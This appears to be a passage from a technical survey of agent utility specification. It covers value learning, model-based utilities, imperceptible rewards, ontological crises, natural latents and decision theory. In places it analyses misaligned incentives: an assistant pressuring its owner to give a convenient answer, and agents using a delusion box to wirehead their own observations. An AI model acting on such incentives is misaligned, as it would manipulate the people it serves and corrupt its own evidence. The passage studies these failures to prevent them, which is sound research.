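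The designer has to write U before the agent starts, and U has to score every history. This was easy for a lamp and a gauge, where the only trick was to alter the gauge. It is much harder when the agent may discover tricks the designer never thought of, because U must already score the histories that contain them. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a badly chosen U. It too computes its own utility, but from the observations alone, so it uses the box.

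Dewey's value-learning agent avoids committing to a single U. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule P(U | h) for how probable each of them is after a history h. The score of a history is the average

Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

so the agent has a reason to find out which function is right. The designer now has to specify the pool and the rule, and the rule is where the trouble starts.

Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its owner wants a tidy desk and that she wants a novel. It can tidy the desk, which is worth 1 if she wants that, but it can write only a poor novel, worth 0.2 if she wants a novel. The unwanted task is worth 0. If the assistant asks her and does what she says, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But if the rule treats whatever she says as conclusive, and the assistant can pressure her into saying "desk", then pressuring her raises its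 expected score to 1, so under that rule it should do so.

A better rule would give no weight to an answer given under pressure, because such an answer carries no information. The probability that she wants a tidy desk would stay at 0.5, tidying the desk would score 0.5, and asking honestly would be the better choice. More generally, if what she wants is a fact that the assistant cannot change, and P(U | h) follows from the assistant's world-model by ordinary conditional probability, then no policy can raise the average probability of a convenient U. Manipulation helps the agent only if the rule gives some evidence more weight than the world-model supports, or if the agent can change what people want.

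*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. A forum discussion of Dewey's design, *value learners and wireheading*, adds that an agent may interfere with its own later values. Whether people call this forward thinking or self-sabotage will depend on whether they favor the earlier values or the later ones.

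### Looking for the goal in a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes its utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard motivates this design with the way he thinks about his dogs. They are out of his sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. This judgement is about his mental model of the dogs, not about anything he can currently see or hear.

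After a history h, the agent adopts the most probable model,

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here q ranges over programs that may include chance events, P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h given the actions, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then calculates the utility of the history in the same way as the function W of the previous section, but uses this learned model instead of a given one. If the agent adopts a different model, it recalculates the utility from that model. The designer no longer has to anticipate every trick, because the agent can learn what each trick does to the world.

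In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise; with probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it has a delusion box that can replace both readings. Its goal is to make one of its actions match "the environment variable that is not observed".

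The agent has to discover that r exists. While it leaves the box alone, its two readings usually run through a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so there must be at least one thing the agent cannot see. If the agent replaces the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been, so something behind the readings must have kept it going. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only the true rules matched the behaviour.

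Once it has the model, the agent leaves the box alone. Because r equals the previous value of s, an agent that saw the last s can match r every time, while one that has been feeding itself false readings has to guess. Each step without a true reading adds a 1% chance that s has changed unexpectedly, so in the long run its guesses are right only half the time. Hibbard's other example gives a similar result for a variable the agent can observe. The variable takes a random new value every fourth step, and the agent has to predict it. Observing the variable gives an average utility of 0.875, and using the box lowers it to 0.5.

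In both examples the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears if the environment is deterministic, since an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing it. The agent would have no reason to keep its sensors working, though it would gain nothing from false readings either. He also says that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents is safe from self-delusion.

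The designer has to supply a description that the agent can match to something in its model. "The environment variable that is not observed" works in the example because the learned model has exactly one such variable. If it had none or several, the description would not identify a variable, and the agent would have to keep searching or give up. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the designer has to assume that the agent will learn a model that contains John Smith and his health. (A later model may also lose a variable that the goal already refers to, which is a separate problem.) Hibbard thinks that people who build agents for the physical world can safely make such assumptions, but he leaves the matching to other algorithms. He says that a model-based goal is impossible without any prior knowledge of the environment.

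His approach also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Some agents have no model in which to look for the goal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an AIXI-style agent that predicts its own future rewards directly, without predicting the environment.

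Hibbard proves that his agent will not replace its goal with an easier one, provided that it changes its program only for a strict improvement, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and no policy that pursues another goal can do better by that function than the best policy for the current goal.

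### Rewards that never appear in the observations

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that don't observe their reward. Its example is Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and probably never sees the result. Such an agent can plan with the expected value of the reward given its history, as W does, but this obscures how much the agent loses by not knowing what its environment is like.

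Kosoy gives an example in which the loss is permanent. An agent presses one of two buttons at every step and always sees the same thing. In one possible world, the left button puts the world in a state worth 1 and the right button puts it in a state worth 0. In the other, these values are swapped. The starting state is worth 1/2, and the agent considers both worlds equally likely. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, every policy has an expected total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The difference, 4.5, is the first agent's regret, and experience can't reduce it. If the expected reward replaces the true one, every step is worth 1/2 to both agents, and the regret seems to be zero.

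This agent cannot learn because the good state and the bad state have no observable difference. Kosoy compares it to an Alice who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no effect anyone could detect. Caring about people in Africa is different because Alice could check on them, even if she never does.

To capture the difference, Kosoy defines reward on what she calls instrumental states. The instrumental state μ of an environment gives the probability of every future sequence of observations for every course of action. Two hidden states with the same μ count as one. A reward function R must be continuous and must satisfy

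R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p. The reason for the equation is that no experiment can distinguish the mixture on the left from a lottery between μ and ν.

Kosoy then proves that for every reward R of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, any bounded score on the results of such an experiment defines a reward of this kind. The experiment may be harmful or even destroy what it measures. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal but sends the machinery out of control and ruins the shape. The agent learns to make paperclips by looking occasionally, and then keeps the shutter closed, so it never sees most of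 the paperclips it makes.

She also shows that agents can learn to pursue some of these rewards when they can see their state but do not know what it is worth. An example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Suitable policies make the average regret per step approach zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. The bound on the regret grows with the time the experiments take, and it holds only if every mistake can be reversed.

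The designer of such an agent must assign a number to every pattern of observable consequences. Any world-model yields such patterns, so the reward function still applies after the agent changes its model, which is an advantage over Hibbard's method. But people don't usually think of health or paperclips as patterns of possible observations. Kosoy leaves open how to extend a reward defined in one familiar model to all instrumental states. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension with the shortest description.

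Death causes a further difficulty. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. A simple way to represent the robot's destruction is to have it receive the same blank observation forever after. All its possible deaths then lead to one instrumental state with one fixed reward, whether or not the person survives, so the robot could not have the goal of giving its life to save someone. Kosoy considers letting dead states have different rewards even though the agent cannot tell them apart. This makes self-sacrifice easy to describe but gives up the guarantee of learning. She thinks an outside adviser who knows about such traps might restore the guarantee, and leaves the proof to future work.

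Her restriction is a condition for learning about a reward and does not show that other goals are incoherent. The agent with two buttons has a well-defined expected utility for each policy, and so would Alice if she cared about the undetectable monster.

Some researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning have since taken up a related problem. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the agent cannot always see its reward and may, for instance, have to ask a human for it. Agents commonly explore by optimism, treating unfamiliar options as good until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that this can fail when rewards are hidden, because the agent may never get the evidence that would correct its overestimates.

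### General utilities for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep AIXI's beliefs and replace its total reward with a much wider class of goals. Their utility function u gives a non-negative number to every possible history, finite or infinite, and the agent chooses a policy π that maximises

V(π) = ∫ u dP_π

where P_π is the probability distribution over histories that results from combining AIXI's mixture of environments with π. Rewards become optional.

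The function u must be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discount for delay. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Continuity also excludes the goal of making a light flash infinitely often, because after any finite history the light could still flash forever or stop.

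Finite histories are in the domain because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. A program may run forever without producing another observation, and no algorithm can find and remove all such programs. The probabilities of the next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose observation A has probability 0.5 and B has probability 0.3, leaving 0.2 missing, and that histories continuing with A have utility 10 and those continuing with B have utility 4. The expected utility then depends on how we interpret the missing 0.2.

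On one reading, the missing 0.2 is the probability that the history ends there, which some researchers equate with the agent's death. The designer then has to assign a utility to the shortened history. If that utility is 0, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, and if it is 7, the expected utility is 6.2 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.6.

The other reading treats the missing 0.2 as ignorance: something will happen next, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what. This leads to imprecise probability, which represents the agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, here one for each way of dividing the missing 0.2 among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary average and in this setting equals the lowest expected utility across the set. In the example, the worst distribution assigns the missing 0.2 to B, so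 the policy's value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's environments, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^{−t}. If the end of the interaction means no more rewards, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent instead expects the lowest rewards the environment allows after the interaction ends, which are 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth Σₜ 2^{−t}(1 + 2^{−t}) = 4/3, so the supposedly pessimistic rule favors the riskier action. If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the two readings agree for AIXI's usual goal.

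The ignorance reading has a mathematical advantage. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, even if the program can't tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if u is continuous, and both u and the probabilities are lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value of a policy and the best achievable value are lower semicomputable too. This can fail on the death reading, for example when some rewards are negative. The gain is modest because good approximations to AIXI's actions were already known to be limit-computable, and the result does not improve on that.

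Neither reading has a strong justification yet. Wyeth and Hutter know of no good argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

Their class of goals can treat death more flexibly than Kosoy's. It can give one utility to a finite history that ends with the robot bodyguard in front of the bullet and another to one that ends with the robot hiding behind a car. But u cannot depend directly on whether the person it was guarding then survives, because her survival is not part of the robot's history. The designer would have to estimate her chance of survival in advance and build the estimate into u.

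The same is true of everything else outside the agent's actions and observations. In this framework, an environment is only a rule that gives the probabilities of observations after each sequence of actions. Suppose two programs always send the agent the same observations, but one computes them by simulating a city full of people and the other uses a lookup table. Both programs correspond to the same environment. An agent might well care which one is running, but the same histories are possible under both, so no utility function on histories can depend on which one it is.

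## What ties a goal to its object

An agent that cares whether its observations come from a simulated city or a lookup table needs a utility function that takes something in its world-model as input, such as a variable for the number of people in the city. Something has to make that variable stand for the people, and keep it standing for them after the agent discovers that its world-model was wrong.

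### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this difficulty for human goals. A person infers from the light reaching her eyes that there are trees, cars and other people around her. These are latent variables, meaning quantities in a world-model that the agent infers rather than observes. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. People care about trees and other people, and hardly at all about the light that reaches their eyes.

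People also care about the actual values of these variables, which may differ from their own estimates. Wentworth's example is someone who went missing ten years ago. A friend may hope that this person has had a happy life since, and may never find out. A person can even value the happiness of people they have never thought about. A world-model doesn't have to list these people in advance, because it can work like a recipe that produces more detail when a question requires it. To make a choice, a person only needs to work out the variables it would affect.

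It is hard to see how a goal can depend on a variable in someone's model and also on the actual state of the world, because the model may be wrong about what exists. A man who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy him. Since there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether he has got what he wanted.

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because, to the agent, a latent variable feels like a pointer to a real thing. The task is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world-model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, and to explain what "correspond" means. (Readers have used the name for several related problems, as Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out.)

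The problem becomes practical when one agent tries to act on behalf of another. Suppose a machine shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If she gives low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the machine may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

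The machine could describe its possible actions and ask the woman to rank them. The result would then depend on how well she can predict what the actions would do, and some of them might not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. The machine could instead use its own, better model, but that model may not contain the variables that her utility function depends on.

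Wentworth thinks some pointers do succeed. The concept of a tree, for example, picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with very different concepts could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Causes and functions

Philosophers have not settled what makes a thought about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that they still dispute what kind of thing a concept is. Two of their proposals apply directly to goals.

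On a causal account, an inner state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Hilary Putnam gave the most famous arguments for requiring a causal link. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet have the same thoughts about what they both call water. Yet her word refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids each has dealt with. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he described an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has had no contact with Churchill, even indirectly, so its track does not depict him.

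This account has plausible implications for Nozick's experience machine. A novelist who plugs in at forty got her concept of readers from real readers, so her wish for readers goes unfulfilled in the machine. Someone who has been in the machine since birth has had no contact with real readers, so her concept would refer to whatever part of the machine gives her the impression of readers, and her wish could come true.

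Every inner state has many causes, so a causal account needs a further principle to determine which of them the state is about. When the lamp from the earlier example comes on, it changes the gauge, the gauge changes a signal in the agent's sensor, and the signal changes a variable in the agent's world-model. Whether the agent should repair the lamp or alter the gauge depends on which of the two the variable is about.

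In Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), an inner state is about whatever it has to match for the mechanisms that use it to do their job. A mechanism's job is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it exists. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies with the direction and distance of the flowers, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. They find food only if the dance matches the nectar's location, and bees still dance today because earlier dances often did match. The dance is therefore about the nectar, even though the dancer's own sensations are a more immediate cause of it.

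Abram Demski defends a more general version in *Teleosemantics* (2023). He holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process might be evolution, learning or design. If engineers adjusted the agent until its variable matched the lamp, and tested it with broken gauges as well as working ones, the variable is about the lamp.

The standard objection to such accounts is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a man, which walks to his house and greets his friends. The copy seems to want things, but no process has selected or adjusted anything in its brain, so on these accounts its inner states are about nothing and it has no goals. Millikan accepts this conclusion. Such accounts also imply that two robots with identical programs could differ in whether they have goals, if an engineer wrote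 one program and an accident produced the other.

A person can have a goal about something that never affects her, such as the hope that the creatures in a galaxy whose light will never arrive live without great suffering. Neither account seems to allow this, because no causal chain runs from that galaxy to anyone's head, and no process could have adjusted a symbol by comparing it with the galaxy. But the hope combines her concepts of a creature, a galaxy and light, which each have an ordinary history. Such concepts can apply to things no one has encountered. Putnam's "water" refers to H₂O everywhere, including places no human can reach, although people have only ever dealt with local samples. The rule that connects bees' dances to places likewise covers fields that no bee has danced about before.

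She can't single out a remote thing that her descriptions don't distinguish from others. Suppose there are two other universes, exactly alike, with no position relative to ours. She can hope that life goes well in both, but nothing about her could make a hope concern one and not the other. Numbers are harder for both accounts, because nobody has causal contact with any of them.

### Diamonds in a new physics

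A further problem arises when an agent replaces the variables in its world-model. In this field, an ontology is the set of things and variables that a world-model uses to describe the world. "Ontology identification" is Nate Soares's name for the problem of finding the things in an agent's current world-model that its goal was originally about. His example in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016) is a diamond maximiser, a system that has to produce as much diamond as possible. The goal is deliberately simple. Specifying it does not require working out what people want, and diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

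Suppose the designers give the system a world-model whose basic objects are atoms, and write a program that counts the carbon atoms in it that have the right bonds. The system then learns nuclear physics and adopts a world-model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The program finds no carbon atoms in this model, so it gives every outcome a score of 0.

The system may still act. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.999999 to the nuclear model and 0.000001 to the old atomic model. The expected utility of each action is then 0.000001 times its score under the atomic model, so the system chooses all its actions using the model it considers almost certainly false.

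Telling the system that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus is only a partial repair. Most carbon nuclei also have six neutrons, but some have seven or eight, and those with eight slowly decay into nitrogen. The old ontology did not distinguish these kinds, so the old goal does not determine whether diamond made of carbon with eight neutrons counts, or counts for less. The agent therefore has to find the old objects in the new model and also decide how to treat distinctions that the old model could not express.

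Hibbard's model-based utility functions run into this problem whenever the agent adopts a model in which the designer's description no longer picks out a variable. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to avoid it by using one fixed ontology of computations for all agents.)

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to translate the goal automatically. He calls the situation an ontological crisis because the agent cannot plan until it has resolved it. One of his examples is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

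His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Each column of a matrix belongs to one starting state. The old model's matrices are T₀ᵃ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ᵃ and A₁. The agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

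The agent needs a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over the old states r. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

U′(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) U(r)

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states doesn't affect how φ relates them. If the models are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are almost identical, φ should come close to this matching.

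To find such a map, he adds a second map ψ, which goes from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) The agent chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

Σ_a D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_a D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

For each column, D measures how badly the second matrix approximates the first, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p log(p/q), and then adds up the results. The product ψT₀ᵃφ is read from right to left. It translates a new state into old states, uses the old model to predict what action a will do, and translates the prediction back. The first term is small if this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model. The second is small if the old model, applied to translated states, predicts the same observations as the new one. The other two terms apply the same tests in the opposite direction. (The formula as printed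 in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, where the matrices have the wrong sizes to be multiplied. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor that can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the second new cell with the second old cell, and the fourth new cell with the third old cell, and it divided the middle cell almost equally between the second and third old cells. The new utility function is therefore 1 for the rightmost cell and 0 for the others, as most people would expect.

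The result is less obvious for a goal about the interior of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether these utilities are the right ones.

Averaging also restricts the new utility function. Every new state has to be a mixture of old ones, so its utility must lie between the lowest and highest old utilities. If the agent discovers that something far worse than anything in its old model is possible, the translated goal cannot represent how bad it is. The criterion also weights all states equally, regardless of how much they matter to the goal, so a map can score well overall while blurring the one distinction the agent cares about.

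### When two maps fit equally well

De Blanc reports that his program found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change could improve. Choosing the best one is sensible, but sometimes no single map is best, as in a case with three old states and four new ones.

A sealed box contains a coin lying heads up, a coin lying tails up, or nothing. These are the three states of the old model. The agent can press a button that turns the coin over, or leave the box alone. It can tell from the box's weight whether there is a coin inside, but it never sees which side is up. The agent's utility is 1 if the box contains a coin lying heads up and 0 otherwise.

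The new model has four states. In X and Y, the box holds a coin, and pressing the button switches between them. In E₁ and E₂, the box is empty, and at every step an empty box is equally likely to be in either. The agent can't tell E₁ from E₂ by weight.

| New state | First map | Utility | Second map | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | heads | 1 | tails | 0 |
| Y | tails | 0 | heads | 1 |
| E₁ | empty | 0 | empty | 0 |
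| E₂ | empty | 0 | empty | 0 |

In both cases, ψ sends heads and tails back to the matching new states and divides "empty" equally between E₁ and E₂. Both maps make de Blanc's total exactly 0. For example, if the agent presses the button in state X, the second map translates X as tails, the old model predicts heads, and ψ translates heads as Y, which is what the new model predicts. The other transitions and the observations also match.

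Splitting the empty state causes no trouble, because both halves get the old utility of 0. Heads and tails do cause trouble. If the agent knows that the box is in state X, it should leave the coin alone on the first map but press the button on the second. Naming X "heads" in the new model doesn't help, because de Blanc's method ignores names.

Even weak evidence about the coin would break the tie. Suppose the box seems slightly heavy 60% of the time when the coin lies heads up and 40% of the time when it lies tails up, and the new model gives the same figures for X and Y respectively. The first map still has a total of 0, but the second now has a total of 0.32, using natural logarithms, because it predicts the wrong frequencies. The tie would also break if the two states changed differently, for instance if a coin lying tails up sometimes turned over by itself. The designer could also require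 the map to preserve the agent's beliefs about the present state. If the agent was sure of heads under the old model and is sure of X under the new one, the map would then match heads to X. De Blanc's criterion does not include these beliefs.

De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt. It is too slow for large models and does not cover new sensors, new actions or continuous quantities. He also suggests using a single large model in which the designer assigns utilities to only some states and the agent generalises to the rest, but he does not say how.

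### Natural latents

De Blanc's method searches for the best available translation. Another approach is to identify which variables are certain to have a translation. Levine frames this as whether a mind that predicts the world as well as we do could use concepts that we cannot express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify a class of variables that are guaranteed to translate between minds that predict equally well.

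In this setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that both include two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give them the same joint probability distribution. Alice's model also has a latent variable Λ, and Bob's has a latent variable Λ_B, which may be completely different. Alice wants to know that Λ will be a function of Λ_B whatever variable Bob uses, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers.

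Her variable must satisfy two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once the value of Λ is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It satisfies the redundancy condition because someone can measure it in any sizeable region of the gas. It satisfies the mediation condition because, once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about the motions in another. Both conditions hold to a close approximation.

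They assume that Bob's variable, Λ_B, also satisfies mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B. The first half of their result is that if Λ is a natural latent, it must be a function of Λ_B. For any fixed value of Λ_B, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent because X₁ and X₂ are. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both equal Λ, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So for each value of Λ_B there is only one possible value of Λ.

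The second half is that no other variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's variable must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors by entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about a variable. In one of their examples, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The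 theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves an average of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

The result means that an agent can sometimes change its ontology without changing what it wants. Suppose its utility depends on a natural latent Λ, and its new model has a variable Λ_B that explains the same connection. Each possible value of Λ_B then allows only one value of Λ, so Λ = g(Λ_B) for a unique function g, and the agent can replace u(Λ) with u(g(Λ_B)). De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal could use this method if its old and new theories predict the same readings in two regions of the gas. It could then find temperature in the quantum model without first finding atoms there.

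### What natural latents leave out

Many variables are not natural latents. Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. No exact natural latent exists in this case. Every combination of readings is possible, so a variable that each sensor determines exactly would have to be a constant, and a constant does not explain why the sensors usually agree. Alice might use the first sensor as her latent variable and Bob the second. Both choices satisfy mediation, but knowing Bob's variable still leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

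The coin in the sealed box fails the theorem's condition for a different reason. The box weighs the same whichever side of the coin is up, so no part of the agent's observations determines which side that is, let alone two separate parts. The same is true of whether a missing person is happy, if that person's life has left no evidence anywhere. The theorem covers variables with several independent traces, and many things people care about have only one trace or none.

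The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the relevant part of the world into X₁ and X₂, and on what to expect of both. This makes it better suited to a new theory that explains familiar predictions than to one that overturns them. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

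Wentworth and Lorell call X₁ and X₂ observables, but their proof requires only that two models contain both variables and give them the same joint distribution. Nobody has to observe either one. In principle, then, Alice and Bob could translate a concern about a galaxy that neither will ever see, as long as they already agreed on variables for two parts of it. When both agents can look at something, their shared observations help them agree on which variable is which. For the unseen galaxy, something else would have to explain why Alice's variable and Bob's stand for the same region, so the pointers problem would come back for X₁ and X₂.

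A natural latent also doesn't determine which of its values are good. Diamond is a promising candidate for a natural latent, since any small piece of a pure diamond reveals the structure of the rest. If the pieces also share the same mixture of carbon nuclei, the latent can record that mixture. The diamond maximiser could then reliably identify the unusual kind of diamond, but would still have to decide whether to count it.

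### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is also meant to explain when different agents will use the same concepts, but it covers a whole system of latent variables at once. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text as small as possible. Information that several answers share should therefore go in one notebook, with nothing else in it.

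Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen at random from two words on that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). If each word has its own notebook, each notebook contains 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Answering a question about the first two words then takes 4 bits, although the two words together contain only 3. A separate notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words, reduces this to 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each of the two words. If the topic notebook isn't tagged with the first word, that word's own notebook has to include the topic again, and the total returns to 4 bits.

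The topic in this example is also a natural latent, since any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Condensation also represents the remaining details, such as whether the second word is "cat" or "dog". This could be useful for goals, because people often care about a particular thing, not just what it has in common with others.

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect when the score for every possible set of questions equals the information in the answers. He proves that any two systems of latent variables that are close to perfect for the same questions must approximately correspond to each other. Demski warns that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory also does not account for the computation required, and he finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. Kirchner applied the scoring rule to small language models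 but did not test whether two good representations of the same data agree.

The correspondence between variables in two agents' models need not be one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, in which a quantity goes up or down by one at each step. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at certain times, and another by its position at other times. He expects a few variables from one summary to approximately determine each variable in the other. A goal that depends on a single variable in the first agent's model would depend on several variables in the second agent's.

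## Goals about propositions

De Blanc's maps and Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are both meant to help rebuild a utility function, defined on the variables of a world-model, when that model changes. But people often want things without having a full model of them. Someone planning a picnic may hope that it will not rain tomorrow. Her hope is an attitude to a proposition, and she could keep it while changing her mind about what rain is made of. Perhaps a goal doesn't have to be defined over the complete states of a model.

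Whether a theory can represent goals in this way depends on what its agents rank by preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents rank lotteries. Agents in later theories rank acts, propositions or computer programs.

### Acts that nobody could perform

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage separates the states of the world, which the agent does not control, from the consequences she may end up with. An act is a function f that gives a consequence f(s) for every state s, and the agent's preferences rank acts. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies his axioms, there are a probability function P on the states and a utility function u on the consequences such that

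f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with probabilities already attached. Savage derives the probabilities from the preferences.

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) discusses an example of Savage's in which John is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten.

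| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Savage finds out which of two events an agent considers more probable by attaching the same prize to each. If she would rather win the prize when E happens than when F happens, she considers E more probable. To find out which of two consequences she likes better, he asks which of two constant acts she prefers, where each act produces one of the consequences in every state. He therefore needs a constant act for every consequence.

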